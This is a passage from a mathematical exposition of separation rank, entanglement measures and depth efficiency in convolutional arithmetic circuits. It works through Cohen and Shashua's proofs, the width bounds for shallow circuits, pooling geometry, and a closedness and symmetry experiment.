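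A function of separation rank 1 is a single product $g(x_I)\,g'(x_J)$. Changing the patches in $I$ multiplies the score by some factor but cannot change how the score varies with the patches in $J$. The four-patch function has separation rank 1 across the halves partition, since the first pair either leaves the second test's result unchanged or sets it to zero. Across the interleaved partition, each of the four settings of $(x_1,x_3)$ requires a different setting of $(x_2,x_4)$, so the function is a sum of no fewer than four products.

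If $h$ is a probability density, rank 1 means that the two groups of patches are statistically independent. A mixture of two distributions, each with independent groups, has rank at most 2. But a classifier's score is usually not a density, and its separation rank describes dependence built into the function (the *modelled correlation*), not correlation in the data. For example, the equality test for two bits has separation rank 2 even if the bits come from independent coin tosses.

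Some functions have infinite separation rank. For example, $e^{xy}$ on the unit square requires infinitely many products, although a few terms of its power series approximate it closely. The separation rank of a function computed by a convolutional arithmetic circuit is always finite, because it equals the rank of a finite matrix.

### Why the two ranks are equal

Cohen and Shashua prove that the separation rank of a circuit's score equals the rank of $[\![A]\!]_{I,J}$ if the representation functions are linearly independent, and if they and the functions $g_\nu$ and $g'_\nu$ are square-integrable. A function is square-integrable if its square has a finite integral.

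The separation rank is at most the matrix rank, even if neither condition holds. If the matrix has rank $R$, it is a sum of $R$ outer products $u_\nu\otimes v_\nu$. Each $u_\nu$ has one entry for each combination of indices in $I$, and using these entries as coefficients for products of representation functions gives a function $g_\nu(x_I)$. In the same way, $v_\nu$ gives a function $g'_\nu(x_J)$. The score is then the sum of the $R$ products $g_\nu(x_I)\,g'_\nu(x_J)$, so its separation rank is at most $R$.

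The other direction starts from the shortest sum of products, with $R$ terms. The difficulty is that $g_\nu$ and $g'_\nu$ may be any square-integrable functions and need not be combinations of representation functions. Let $V$ be the set of all weighted sums of products of representation functions over the patches in $I$, and $V'$ the corresponding set for $J$. Each $g_\nu$ splits into a part $p_\nu$ in $V$ and a remainder $\delta_\nu$ orthogonal to $V$, which means that the integral of $\delta_\nu$ times any member of $V$ is zero. Splitting $g'_\nu$ likewise gives

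$$g_\nu g'_\nu=p_\nu p'_\nu+p_\nu\delta'_\nu+\delta_\nu p'_\nu+\delta_\nu\delta'_\nu.$$

The last three terms are orthogonal to every product of representation functions over all $N$ patches. The score $h$ is a weighted sum of such products, so these terms cancel when summed over $\nu$, leaving $h=\sum_\nu p_\nu p'_\nu$. The lists $u_\nu$ and $v_\nu$ contain the coefficients of $p_\nu$ and $p'_\nu$. Because the representation functions are linearly independent, $h$ has only one set of coefficients, so $[\![A]\!]_{I,J}=\sum_\nu u_\nu\otimes v_\nu$. The rank of the matrix is therefore at most $R$.

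For the four-patch function, the second direction follows directly. Its matrix is also a table of outputs, with the settings of one group as rows and those of the other as columns. If the function is a sum of $R$ products, each a function of one group times a function of the other, then the matrix is a sum of $R$ outer products and its rank is at most $R$.

The linear independence condition is necessary. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ were the same function $f$, the coefficient matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ would have rank 2, but the score would be $2f(x_1)f(x_2)$, a single product. In that case one removes the redundant function and rewrites the tensor with a smaller $M$. ReLU fails the integrability condition over the whole line because its square has an infinite integral, but Cohen and Shashua point out that pixel values are bounded, so it is enough to consider the functions on a bounded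 region.

### A sum counts as dependence

Separation rank measures how far a function is from a product, which can conflict with the everyday sense of "interaction". Suppose the score is $g(x_I)+g'(x_J)$. A given change to the patches in $I$ then changes the score by the same amount whatever the patches in $J$ are, so a statistician would say that the two groups do not interact. But the sum equals $g(x_I)\cdot1+1\cdot g'(x_J)$, and its separation rank is 2 unless $g$ or $g'$ is constant.

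In the four-patch example, let the score count how many of the two equality tests succeed instead of multiplying their results. Across the halves partition the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&2\\1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&1\\2&1&1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, compared with 1 for the product.

*Radial Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) defines additive separability, where a function is a sum of functions of single coordinates, and multiplicative separability, where it is a product of them. Its main example of the additive kind is the squared distance from the origin, $x^2+y^2$, which has separation rank 2. The function $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}=e^{-x^2}e^{-y^2}$ has separation rank 1. Each function determines the other, and they put the points of the plane in opposite orders.

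Separation rank is a property of the scores, so classifiers that make the same decisions can have different ranks. Taking the logarithm of every class's score, as SimNets do for numerical reasons, leaves the predicted class unchanged but can turn a product into a sum, which raises the rank from 1 to 2. Adding 1 to every score also leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it raises the rank of $g(x_I)\,g'(x_J)$ from 1 to 2 whenever both factors vary. A rank of 2 is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful relation between two regions. These effects matter less for ranks in the billions, because adding a constant changes the rank by at most 1, and a sum of two functions that each depend on one region has rank at most 2.

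### A high rank can come from negligible terms

A more serious problem arises because rank counts terms without regard to their size. Take the halves matrix of the four-patch function, which has rank 1, and add 0.001 times the identity matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.001&0&0&1\\0&0.001&0&0\\0&0&0.001&0\\1&0&0&1.001\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is now 4, the maximum. The added term equals 0.001 if $x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$, and 0 otherwise, so it changes 4 of the 16 outputs by 0.001 each. A classifier that outputs yes when the score exceeds 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. In the version with 32 pairs of bits, the same step raises the rank across the halves partition from 1 to about 4.3 billion but changes no output by more than 0.001.

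The rank of a matrix does not capture this difference, but its *singular values* do. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms $\sigma_k\,a_k\otimes b_k$, where the lists $a_k$ have Euclidean length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and the same holds for the lists $b_k$. The weights $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$ are the singular values, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The matrix above has singular values 2.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001.

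Physicists use the same numbers to measure *entanglement*, the dependence between two parts of a quantum system. Levine and colleagues show that the state of $N$ particles and the score of a circuit with $N$ patches have the same form, with one coefficient tensor each. Three measures of entanglement therefore apply directly to networks. The first is the rank itself, which physicists call the Schmidt number. The other two depend on the shares $\rho_k=\sigma_k^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, which add up to 1:

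$$S=-\sum_k\rho_k\ln\rho_k,\qquad D=\sqrt{1-\rho_1}.$$

$S$ is the *entanglement entropy*, which Alexander and colleagues use as their measure. It is 0 when only one singular value is non-zero and reaches its maximum, $\ln R$, when $R$ singular values are equal. $D$ is the distance from $h$ to the nearest separable function, divided by the size of $h$. The size of a function here is its $L^2$ norm, the square root of the integral of its square, and the distance between two functions is the size of their difference. Without the division, doubling the score would double the distance.

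The next table compares the measures on the four-patch functions, with sums over the 16 inputs in place of integrals.

| Function | Partition | Rank | Entropy $S$ | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two tests | Halves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of the two tests | Interleaved | 4 | 1.386 | 0.866 |
| Product plus the 0.001 term | Halves | 4 | 0.000012 | 0.00087 |
| Sum of the two tests | Halves | 2 | 0.130 | 0.169 |

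The second and third functions have the same rank, but their distances from a product differ by a factor of 1,000. However, the formula for $D$ gives the distance between functions only if the representation functions are orthonormal, meaning that each has size 1 and is orthogonal to the others. This holds for $b$ and $1-b$ on bits but not for typical filters. One can always switch to an orthonormal set and adjust the first convolution to keep the score the same. The switch preserves the rank but generally changes the singular values, so entropies computed from raw coefficients depend partly on how one writes the network.

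Another remedy is to keep counting terms but allow a small error. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning*, define the *effective separation rank* as the lowest separation rank of any function that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ on every input. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the perturbed function has effective rank 1. They needed this version because they studied what language models retain from earlier training examples, which enters the weights only through very small updates. They acknowledge that differences in exact rank, which earlier work on networks used, could in principle come entirely from terms too small to matter. Their definition restores the error tolerance from Beylkin and Mohlenkamp's original definition.

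A tolerance can change the count drastically even when the dependence is real. In the version with 32 pairs across the interleaved partition, the matrix is an identity matrix with $2^{32}$ rows. We can assign each row a list of 9,000 random signs, scaled to length 1. A standard probability bound shows that some choice of signs keeps the inner product of any two different lists below 0.1 in absolute value, while each list's product with itself is 1. The table of these inner products has rank at most 9,000, and each entry is within 0.1 of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. A score with an effective rank of 9,000 can therefore reproduce every decision of a function whose exact rank is 4.3 billion.

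### What the rank implies about distance

In an appendix to their paper, Cohen and Shashua work out how rank and distance are related. In one direction there is a general bound. If the separation rank is $R$, at most $R$ shares are non-zero, so the largest is at least $1/R$, and

$$D\le\sqrt{1-\frac1R}.$$

A low rank thus limits how far a function can be from a product, but only loosely. The bound on $D$ is 0.71 for rank 2, 0.95 for rank 10 and 0.995 for rank 100. Since $D$ cannot exceed 1, the bound barely increases between rank 100 and rank one billion, whereas the largest possible entropy rises from 4.6 to 20.7.

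There is no general bound in the other direction. Cohen and Shashua note that a function can have high separation rank and still be very close to a separable one if one singular value dominates the rest. The 0.001 example is one such case.

They do, however, recover a lower bound for the case they need. Their proof that a deep circuit can reach a high rank uses one particular choice of weights. With those weights, all the non-zero singular values are equal if the representation functions are orthonormal, so the distance is exactly $\sqrt{1-1/R}$, as in the interleaved row of the table. A change of representation functions extends the result to any linearly independent set. Their upper and lower bounds on the highest rank an architecture can reach therefore have counterparts for the greatest distance it can reach.

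The rank across a given partition takes its highest possible value for almost all settings of a circuit's weights. Cohen and Shashua have no such theorem for the distance from separable functions, so their analysis does not show how many of these settings also give a function far from separable. They leave the behaviour of the distance across the weights to future research.

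## Comparing a deep network with a shallow one

To show that a shallow circuit cannot match a deep one at a reasonable size, it is enough to find one partition across which their ranks differ widely. The proof gives an upper bound on the shallow circuit's rank that grows with its width, and a much larger lower bound on the deep circuit's rank. To match the deep circuit, the shallow one must be wide enough for its upper bound to reach that lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used the interleaved partition to show that, for almost all weights of the deep circuit, this width grows exponentially with the number of patches.

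In their 2017 overview, Cohen and colleagues call architecture A *expressively efficient* relative to architecture B if two conditions hold. First, A can reproduce anything B computes with at most proportional growth in size, measured by the number of channels. Second, A computes some functions that B can reproduce only by growing faster than in proportion. The efficiency is *complete* if random weights for A, drawn from any continuous distribution, give such a function with probability 1. The deep circuit meets the first condition because it can copy any shallow circuit with the same number of channels. The second condition and completeness require a proof.

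### The shallow circuit's rank is at most its width

A shallow circuit with $Z$ channels is a CP decomposition with $Z$ terms, so its rank is at most $Z$ across any partition. Each term contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 because its entries can be regrouped. For four patches, this gives

$$a_{d_1}b_{d_2}c_{d_3}e_{d_4}=(a_{d_1}c_{d_3})\,(b_{d_2}e_{d_4}).$$

The first bracket depends only on the row of the interleaved matrix and the second only on the column, so if the deep circuit's matrix has rank $R$, a shallow circuit needs at least $R$ channels to compute the same function. This holds whether or not the shallow circuit shares its weights.

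### The deep circuit's rank squares at every level

Cohen and colleagues prove that when the deep circuit pools in pairs, its coefficient tensor has CP rank at least $r^{N/2}$ for almost all weights (Theorem 1). Here $r=\min\{r_0,M\}$ is the smaller of the circuit's first hidden width $r_0$ and the number $M$ of representation functions. They prove the bound by showing that the interleaved matrix has rank at least $r^{N/2}$.

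The proof works upwards through the network. After the first pooling step, the coefficients of a channel that covers patches 1 and 2 form the matrix $P$ of the hierarchical Tucker decomposition. This $M$-by-$M$ matrix is a sum of $r_0$ outer products $u^{1,\alpha}\otimes u^{2,\alpha}$ with weights $p_\alpha$, so its rank is at most $r$. Some weights give rank $r$. For example, if the first $r$ lists at each patch are $(1,0,0,\dots)$, $(0,1,0,\dots)$ and so on, the remaining lists are zero and every $p_\alpha$ is 1, then $P$ has $r$ ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

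The next pooling step multiplies a channel for patches 1 and 2 by a channel for patches 3 and 4. Matricization turns this outer product into a Kronecker product, so the ranks multiply to $r\cdot r=r^2$. Each further level squares the rank again, to $r^4$ at the third level and $r^{N/2}$ after all $\log_2N$ levels.

This leaves a gap, because every level also adds up the matrices of several channels, and matrices can cancel. For example, two copies of the identity matrix with weights $1$ and $-1$ add up to zero. But the weights can be chosen freely, and the matrices they multiply don't depend on them. The sum $x_1I+x_2I$ loses rank only if $x_1=-x_2$, a line in the plane of possible weights. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that if at least one matrix in a weighted sum has rank $R$ or more, then so does the sum, for almost all choices of the weights.

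Arguments from matrix rank were already common in circuit complexity, the study of how large a circuit must be to compute a given function. Measure theory was less common there because a general circuit has no weights to vary. The result was new in tensor analysis. Hackbusch and Kühn had motivated the hierarchical decomposition with one tensor that needs exponentially many CP terms, and the theorem shows that almost every tensor the decomposition produces needs exponentially many.

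### Why the exceptions have no volume

A matrix has rank at least $R$ exactly when some choice of $R$ rows and $R$ columns gives a block with a non-zero determinant. A determinant is a polynomial in the matrix entries, which here are polynomials in the network's weights. Each determinant is therefore a polynomial in the weights, and the rank can fall below $R$ only where that polynomial is zero.

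A non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots, so its zero set has length zero. A non-zero polynomial in two variables $x$ and $y$ can be written as a polynomial in $x$ whose coefficients are polynomials in $y$. At least one coefficient is not the zero polynomial, so the coefficients all vanish together for at most finitely many values of $y$. For every other $y$, the zero set meets the horizontal line at height $y$ in only finitely many points, so its area is zero. Adding one variable at a time extends the argument to any number of weights.

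In the four-patch circuit with 21 weights, one can list the exceptions. Its interleaved matrix is the Kronecker product of $P$ and $Q$, the matrices of the two pairs, times the output weight $c$. The determinant is

$$c^4(\det P)^2(\det Q)^2,\qquad \det P=p_1p_2\,\det U_1\,\det U_2,$$

where the columns of $U_i$ are the two lists of weights at patch $i$, and $\det Q$ has the same form. The rank falls below 4 only if the output weight is zero, one of the four weights in the second convolution is zero, or the two lists at some patch are proportional. Random weights from a continuous distribution meet none of these conditions, with probability 1.

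Cohen and Shashua later generalised this step to any partition and any circuit of this type. If the rank reaches its maximum, $R$, for some choice of weights, then some $R$-by-$R$ block has a non-zero determinant there. This determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and since it is not the zero polynomial, it is non-zero for almost all weights. The rank therefore equals $R$ for almost all weights. For each partition, the weights that give a lower rank form a set with no volume. There are finitely many partitions, so the union of these sets also has no volume, and a single random draw of the weights reaches the maximum rank for every partition at once.

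A single suitable example therefore proves the depth theorem. The circuit that tests pairs of patches for equality is one, because each of its $N/2$ tests multiplies the rank by $r$. This circuit uses the same weights at every position, so the theorem also holds for a deep circuit with weight sharing. The shallow circuit still needs exponential width, even though Cohen and colleagues let it have separate weights at every position.

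### The width in numbers

When $r_0\le M$, the bound is exact for almost all weights. Each pair of patches has $r_0$ possible products $u^{1,\alpha}\otimes u^{2,\alpha}$, and the later layers only multiply and add these products. Expanding the network therefore gives a sum of at most $r_0^{N/2}$ outer products, and a shallow circuit with one channel per outer product computes the same function.

The table takes $M=2$, two channels in every hidden layer of the deep circuit, one output and no weight sharing.

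| Patches | Weights in the deep circuit | Channels the shallow circuit needs | Weights in the shallow circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 36 |
| 16 | 122 | 256 | 8,448 |
| 64 | 506 | 4,294,967,296 | about 554 billion |

The first row agrees with the CP rank of 4 found earlier for the four-patch function. Doubling the number of patches roughly doubles the size of the deep circuit but squares the width of the shallow one. If the deep circuit shares its weights, the 64-patch version has only 26 weights, while the shallow circuit's requirement in the last row stays the same. With the more realistic $M=r_0=100$, the shallow circuit would need $10^{64}$ channels.

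These figures are for pooling in pairs. For pooling windows of four patches, such as 2-by-2 squares, Cohen and Shashua prove a lower bound with exponent $N/4$ instead of $N/2$. For 64 patches and $r=2$, that bound is 65,536 channels.

The bound does not depend on the widths of the later layers. A shallow circuit needs at least $2^{N/2}$ channels to match even a deep circuit with two channels in its first hidden layer and one in each later layer.

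### Approximation

In practice nobody needs an exact copy of a function, so the result would matter little if a narrow shallow circuit could come as close as one liked. A lower bound on CP rank does not exclude this. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, the tensor

$$W=a\otimes a\otimes b+a\otimes b\otimes a+b\otimes a\otimes a$$

has CP rank 3. But the two-term tensor

$$\frac1\varepsilon\Bigl[(a+\varepsilon b)\otimes(a+\varepsilon b)\otimes(a+\varepsilon b)-a\otimes a\otimes a\Bigr]$$

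differs from $W$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any entry (for $\varepsilon$ below 1), so two terms can approximate $W$ to any accuracy without ever reaching it.

Matrices do not behave this way, and the proof works through matrix rank. By a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936, the closest matrix of rank at most $Z$ keeps the $Z$ largest singular values and discards the rest. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of the discarded values. If the deep circuit's matrix has rank above $Z$, at least one discarded value is not zero, and every shallow circuit with $Z$ channels stays at least that far away. In terms of the shares $\rho_k$ of the squared singular values, the error relative to the size of the function is at least

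$$\sqrt{\rho_{Z+1}+\rho_{Z+2}+\cdots}.$$

This formula holds for the score functions themselves if the representation functions are orthonormal. Cohen and colleagues show that the distance is still positive if the representation functions are only linearly independent, because a sequence of score functions can converge to the deep circuit's function only if its coefficient tensors converge to that function's coefficient tensor.

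For the equality test on 32 pairs of bits, all $2^{32}$ shares are equal. A shallow circuit with a million channels can capture about 0.02% of the total, so its relative error is above 0.999.

Other weights give a much smaller error. Suppose each equality test returns 1 when both bits are 1 but only 0.1 when both are 0. Multiplying out the 32 tests gives $2^{32}$ products, and one that requires $k$ of the pairs to be zeros has coefficient $0.1^k$. No coefficient is zero, so the exact rank is still about 4.3 billion. But a shallow circuit that keeps only the $1+32+496=529$ products with $k\le2$ computes each of the $2^{64}$ outputs to within 0.001, with a relative error of about 6%. Small changes to the deep circuit's weights change its function only slightly, so the weights that allow such a close approximation fill a region of positive volume.

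The theorem guarantees that a narrow shallow circuit cannot approximate the function *arbitrarily* well. For each draw of the weights, the shallow circuit's error has a positive lower bound, but no single positive bound holds for almost all draws. The abstract's claim that a shallow network needs exponential size even to approximate these functions is easy to read as a stronger guarantee. By contrast, Telgarsky's theorem guarantees a fixed error of $1/64$, but only for one function per depth.

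A shallow circuit can need far fewer channels to reproduce a function's decisions than to reproduce its scores, as the score with an effective rank of 9,000 showed for the 32-pair equality test. Only 200 channels are enough to make all of that test's decisions. Each channel gets a random selection of the pairs and multiplies together a factor of $-1$ for every bit in those pairs that equals 1. This is a product of one factor per bit, as a shallow circuit requires. If every pair matches, the minus signs cancel and all channels return 1. If some pair does not match, each channel is equally likely to return 1 or $-1$, and the average of 200 channels exceeds 0.5 with a probability below $1.4\times10^{-11}$. There are about 4.3 billion patterns of mismatched pairs, so the chance that the average exceeds 0.5 for any of them is below 6%. Some choice of selections therefore keeps the average at or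 below 0.5 for every pattern, so a threshold of 0.5 makes every decision correctly.

### Removing only some of the layers

The comparison so far is between one hidden layer and the full $L=\log_2N$. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues compare intermediate depths. They cut a circuit short after $L_2$ hidden layers by letting the last of these pool all the remaining positions at once. For almost all weights of a deeper circuit, the shortened one needs at least

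$$r^{\,2^{L-L_2}}$$

channels in its last hidden layer to match it, where $r$ is now the smallest width among the deeper circuit's representation layer and first $L_2$ hidden layers.

The proof uses a different partition, which puts alternate blocks of $2^{L_2-1}$ patches in $I$ and $J$. In the shortened circuit, each channel of the last hidden layer multiplies functions that each depend on one block. The partition doesn't split any block, so each of these channels contributes a matrix of rank at most 1, as in the shallow circuit. The deeper circuit still merges the blocks in pairs, and its rank squares at each level from there on. For 64 patches, where the full circuit has six hidden layers, the bound gives the following widths.

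| Layers removed | Layers left | Channels needed, $r=2$ | Channels needed, $r=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | $10^8$ |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | $10^{16}$ |
| 4 | 2 | 65,536 | $10^{32}$ |
| 5 | 1 | about 4.3 billion | $10^{64}$ |

Removing $k$ layers from the full circuit raises $r$ to the power $2^k$, so the width grows double exponentially with $k$. Removing one layer of six is practical when there are few channels, since it only squares the width.

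The bound depends on the depth of the shallower circuit but not on how many more layers the deeper one has. A one-layer circuit needs at least $r^{N/2}$ channels to match a circuit with two hidden layers, and the bound is the same for a circuit with six. The main theorem therefore shows the benefit of adding a second layer, and only the appendix shows that further layers add anything.

Cohen and colleagues take this as support for pooling over small windows, which leaves room for more layers. They also suggest that pooling may serve more to factorise the function than to make the network insensitive to small shifts of the image, which is its usual justification. As evidence, they point out that successful networks often use windows much smaller than the shifts they are supposed to tolerate. This fits the theory, but the bounds concern only width and do not predict which window size gives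 the best accuracy.

### Random weights and trained weights

"Almost all weights" describes a network whose weights come from a continuous distribution, which is a reasonable assumption before training. Training then changes the weights to fit the data, and the theorem does not rule out that they approach the exceptional set or land in it. In the four-patch circuit, for instance, setting one weight of the second convolution to zero is enough to lower the rank, and some training methods set weights to exactly zero.

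The theorem also applies to untrained networks. A deep circuit with random weights classifies images no better than chance, yet with probability 1 a shallow circuit needs exponential width to compute the same function. Depth efficiency therefore doesn't distinguish a good network from a useless one with the same architecture. The theorem also concerns only the width a shallow circuit needs to reproduce the particular function that the deep one computes. A different function might solve the same task equally well, so the theorem doesn't compare how well the two architectures can perform at a task.

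*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) shows that depth efficiency still occurs with ReLU activations and max pooling but, unlike in these circuits, is not complete.

### Are the extra functions useful?

Any network of practical size can compute only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the overview that a deep network can compute more functions than a shallow one and still compute none that are useful for real tasks. To explain why deep networks work, one also has to know which functions those tasks require.

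Cohen and Shashua offered a partial answer a year after the depth theorem. They read the same inequalities as bounds on separation rank, which measures how strongly a circuit can relate two groups of patches. The deep circuit reaches exponentially high separation ranks across certain partitions, determined by its pooling windows, while a shallow circuit of modest width does not do so across any. On this account, depth lets a network of modest size model strong correlation across those partitions.

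This identifies what the extra functions have in common, which the original theorem did not. However, that shared property makes them useful only for tasks that require such correlation, and random networks have the same high ranks.

Cohen and Shashua also tested the shallow circuit on artificial black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels. One task was to tell whether a blob had few or many gaps, and the other was to tell whether it was symmetric. With 4,096 channels, the shallow circuit reached about 62% accuracy on the first task and 77% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. The deep circuits did better on both tasks, even with pooling windows that did not suit the task. The shallow circuit's accuracy was about as low on the training images as on new ones, so it had trouble fitting even the training data.

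That agrees with the theory, but limited rank may not be the cause. The shallow circuit that Cohen and Shashua define shares its weights across positions, so rearranging the pixels cannot change its score. If they trained it in that form, it could use only the number of white pixels in each image, and extra channels would not have helped. A shallow circuit with separate weights at each position would have been a fairer test of how much limited rank hurts performance.

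## Checking which regions the pooling geometry favours

A single partition with a high rank, such as the interleaved partition, is enough to prove depth efficiency. Across other partitions, the same deep circuit may be almost as limited as a shallow one. Cohen and Shashua derived lower and upper bounds on the highest rank that a deep circuit can reach across any partition. The bounds depend on the *pooling geometry*, the choice of which positions each pooling window groups together.

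### Counting the windows that a partition splits

Their deep circuit uses pooling windows of size 4. The first pooling step merges patches 1 to 4, patches 5 to 8 and so on, the next merges these groups into groups of 16, and $L=\log_4N$ steps cover the whole input. A partition *splits* a group if the group has patches in both $I$ and $J$. Let $S$ be the number of four-patch groups that the partition splits. Then the highest rank the circuit can reach is at least

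$$\min\{r_0,M\}^S,$$

where $r_0$ is the width of the first hidden layer and $M$ the number of representation functions.

The proof gives weights that reach this rank. For black and white pixels with the representation functions $b$ and $1-b$, these weights make each group of four return 1 if its pixels all have the same colour and 0 otherwise. If the partition splits a group, whether one against three or two against two, the pixels on the two sides have to match, and the group's matrix has rank 2. If the whole group lies on one side, its matrix is a single row or column and has rank 1. The later layers multiply the results of all the groups, which also multiplies their ranks, so $S$ split groups give a total rank of $2^S$.

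As before, the rank reaches its maximum for almost all weights, so the lower bound holds for almost all weights too.

### The upper bound, one level at a time

The upper bound assigns a cap to every group, starting with single patches and working upwards. A single patch has a cap of 1, because its coefficients form a list. Every larger group consists of four smaller ones, with caps $c_1,\dots,c_4$. Let $m$ be the number of its patches in $I$ or the number in $J$, whichever is smaller, and let $r$ be the width of the hidden layer that merges the four. The cap on the larger group is then

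$$c=\min\{M^m,\;r\,c_1c_2c_3c_4\}.$$

The expression before the comma is the smaller dimension of the group's matrix, and the matrix's rank cannot exceed it. The expression after the comma holds because pooling multiplies the ranks of the four smaller matrices, as in the depth proof. The next convolution then adds up $r$ such products, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. The same formula, applied to the whole input with the last hidden width $r_{L-1}$, bounds the rank of the full matrix.

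A one-sided group has $m=0$, so its cap is $M^0=1$ regardless of the widths. The effect is largest high in the hierarchy. With 8 channels in every layer, the product rule alone would allow a group of 64 patches to have rank $2^{63}$. If all 64 patches are on one side, the cap is 1, and nothing the circuit computes within that group contributes to the rank.

With $N=1024$, $M=2$ and 8 channels in each of the five hidden layers, the interleaved partition splits all 256 groups of four, so the maximum rank is at least $2^{256}$, about $10^{77}$. For the upper bound, each group of four has two patches on each side, so its cap is $\min\{2^2,8\}=4$. The caps at the following levels are $2^8$, $2^{32}$ and $2^{128}$, and the bound for the whole input is $2^{512}$, which is just the number of rows.

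The true maximum depends on weight sharing. With separate weights at every position, the circuit can reach $2^{512}$. If the weights are shared, the two patches of a group that lie on the same side are interchangeable, so their four settings reduce to three distinct cases (both 1, both 0, or mixed) and the maximum is $3^{256}$, about $10^{122}$.

Under the halves partition, each of the four groups of 256 patches lies entirely on one side, so all four caps are 1. The rank of the whole matrix is therefore at most $r_4$, the width of the last hidden layer, which is 8 in this example. The last hidden layer would need $2^{256}$ channels to reach even the lower bound for the interleaved partition.

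### From index patterns to image patterns

The theorem refers only to the numbering of the patches. What it implies for an image depends on where the patches of each group lie. With the usual 2-by-2 windows, Cohen and Shashua number a block clockwise from its top-left corner, and then number blocks of blocks in the same order. The top-left 4-by-4 corner of the image is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&5&6\\4&3&8&7\\13&14&9&10\\16&15&12&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

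The odd-numbered patches form one colour of a checkerboard, with two in every 2-by-2 block. A group of $4^l$ patches is a square with sides of $2^l$ patches. The four largest groups are the quadrants of the image, so the halves partition assigns two whole quadrants to each side. Separating the left half of the image from the right also keeps the quadrants whole, so the cap of $r_4$ applies there too.

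Most partitions fall between these extremes. Checkerboards with larger cells show how the rank declines as the two regions become less intertwined. For cells wider than one pixel, no group of four is split, so $S=0$ and the theorem's lower bound is only 1. This bound is too weak, because the circuit can run the same colour test on larger groups by adding up its channels in a later layer. The table uses the stronger bound this gives.

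| Side of each cell, in pixels | Smallest groups split | Maximum rank is at least | Maximum rank is at most (8 channels per layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 groups of 4 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{512}$ |
| 2 | 64 groups of 16 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{255}$ |
| 4 | 16 groups of 64 | 65,536 | $2^{63}$ |
| 8 | 4 groups of 256 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 16 | the whole image | 2 | 8 |

Square windows therefore favour relations between nearby pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is why square windows suit natural images, where nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones.

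### Changing the windows

An example with four patches shows the effect of changing the geometry. Suppose the function is "$x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$" and the pooling windows have size 2. If the circuit pools neighbours, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the halves partition separates the two windows. The function's matrix across that partition is the 4-by-4 identity, because the function is 1 exactly when $(x_1,x_2)=(x_3,x_4)$. Its rank is 4, so the last hidden layer needs 4 channels, one for each setting of $(x_1,x_2)$. The first hidden layer also needs 4, since the last one can only combine the products it receives.

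If the circuit pools 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead, each equality test takes place inside one window. Two channels in the first hidden layer and one in the last are now enough, and the number of weights falls from 68 to 21. With shared weights, a circuit that pools neighbours cannot distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$, so it cannot compute this function at any width, but the other circuit can.

For images, Cohen and Shashua propose pooling windows that join each position with its left–right reflection, its top–bottom reflection and its reflection in both directions. If every pooling step on the 32-by-32 image uses windows of this kind, the left–right partition splits all 256 windows in the first step, and the maximum rank across the partition rises from at most $r_4$ to at least $2^{256}$.

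Other partitions lose rank in return. One example is a pattern of vertical stripes, with column 1 in $I$, columns 2 and 3 in $J$, columns 4 and 5 in $I$, and so on in pairs up to column 32. Repeated folding keeps the columns of $I$ and $J$ in separate groups until the last pooling step. The pixel checkerboard does not lose rank. In a grid with an even number of columns, a pixel and its left–right reflection have opposite colours, so the partition still splits every window.

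| Partition | Square windows | Reflecting windows |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel checkerboard | at least $2^{256}$ | at least $2^{256}$ |
| Left half and right half | at most $r_4$ | at least $2^{256}$ |
| Vertical stripes | at least $2^{256}$ | at most $r_4$ |

The reflecting circuit can barely relate the stripes, even though they are finely interleaved. A circuit's ability to relate the two sides depends on how early it merges positions from them, which corresponds to how close together the positions are only when the windows are square.

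### The closedness and symmetry experiment

Cohen and Shashua tested the prediction on the same 32-by-32 images that the shallow circuit had performed poorly on. Each image shows a *blob*, a randomly distorted oval with holes in it. They gave each blob two scores.

*Closedness* is the number of pixels in the blob divided by the number in its *closure*, a version of the blob with small gaps filled in. To compute the closure, they first turned on every pixel that had an active neighbour above, below, left or right, and then turned off every pixel that had an inactive neighbour. Whether the closure fills a pixel depends only on pixels at most two steps away, so closedness is built from local relations. *Symmetry* is the fraction of the blob's pixels that overlap with its mirror image when the blob is flipped left to right within its bounding box.

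For each score, the top 40% of the images formed the class "high" and the bottom 40% formed the class "low". The middle 20% was discarded. Each task had 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images.

The deep circuit treated every pixel as a patch and used $b$ and $1-b$ as its representation functions. It had five hidden layers of equal width, between 8 and 128 channels. One version used *square pooling*, with ordinary 2-by-2 windows, and the other used *mirror pooling*, with windows that join positions with their left–right reflections. The choice of windows does not affect the number of weights, so with weight sharing both versions have 288 weights at width 8 and 66,048 at width 128. Cohen and Shashua trained both for 48 passes through the training set with the same settings.

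Square pooling did clearly better than mirror pooling on closedness and clearly worse on symmetry. This reversal is the most convincing part of the result, because if one geometry had simply been easier to train, it would probably have done better on both tasks.

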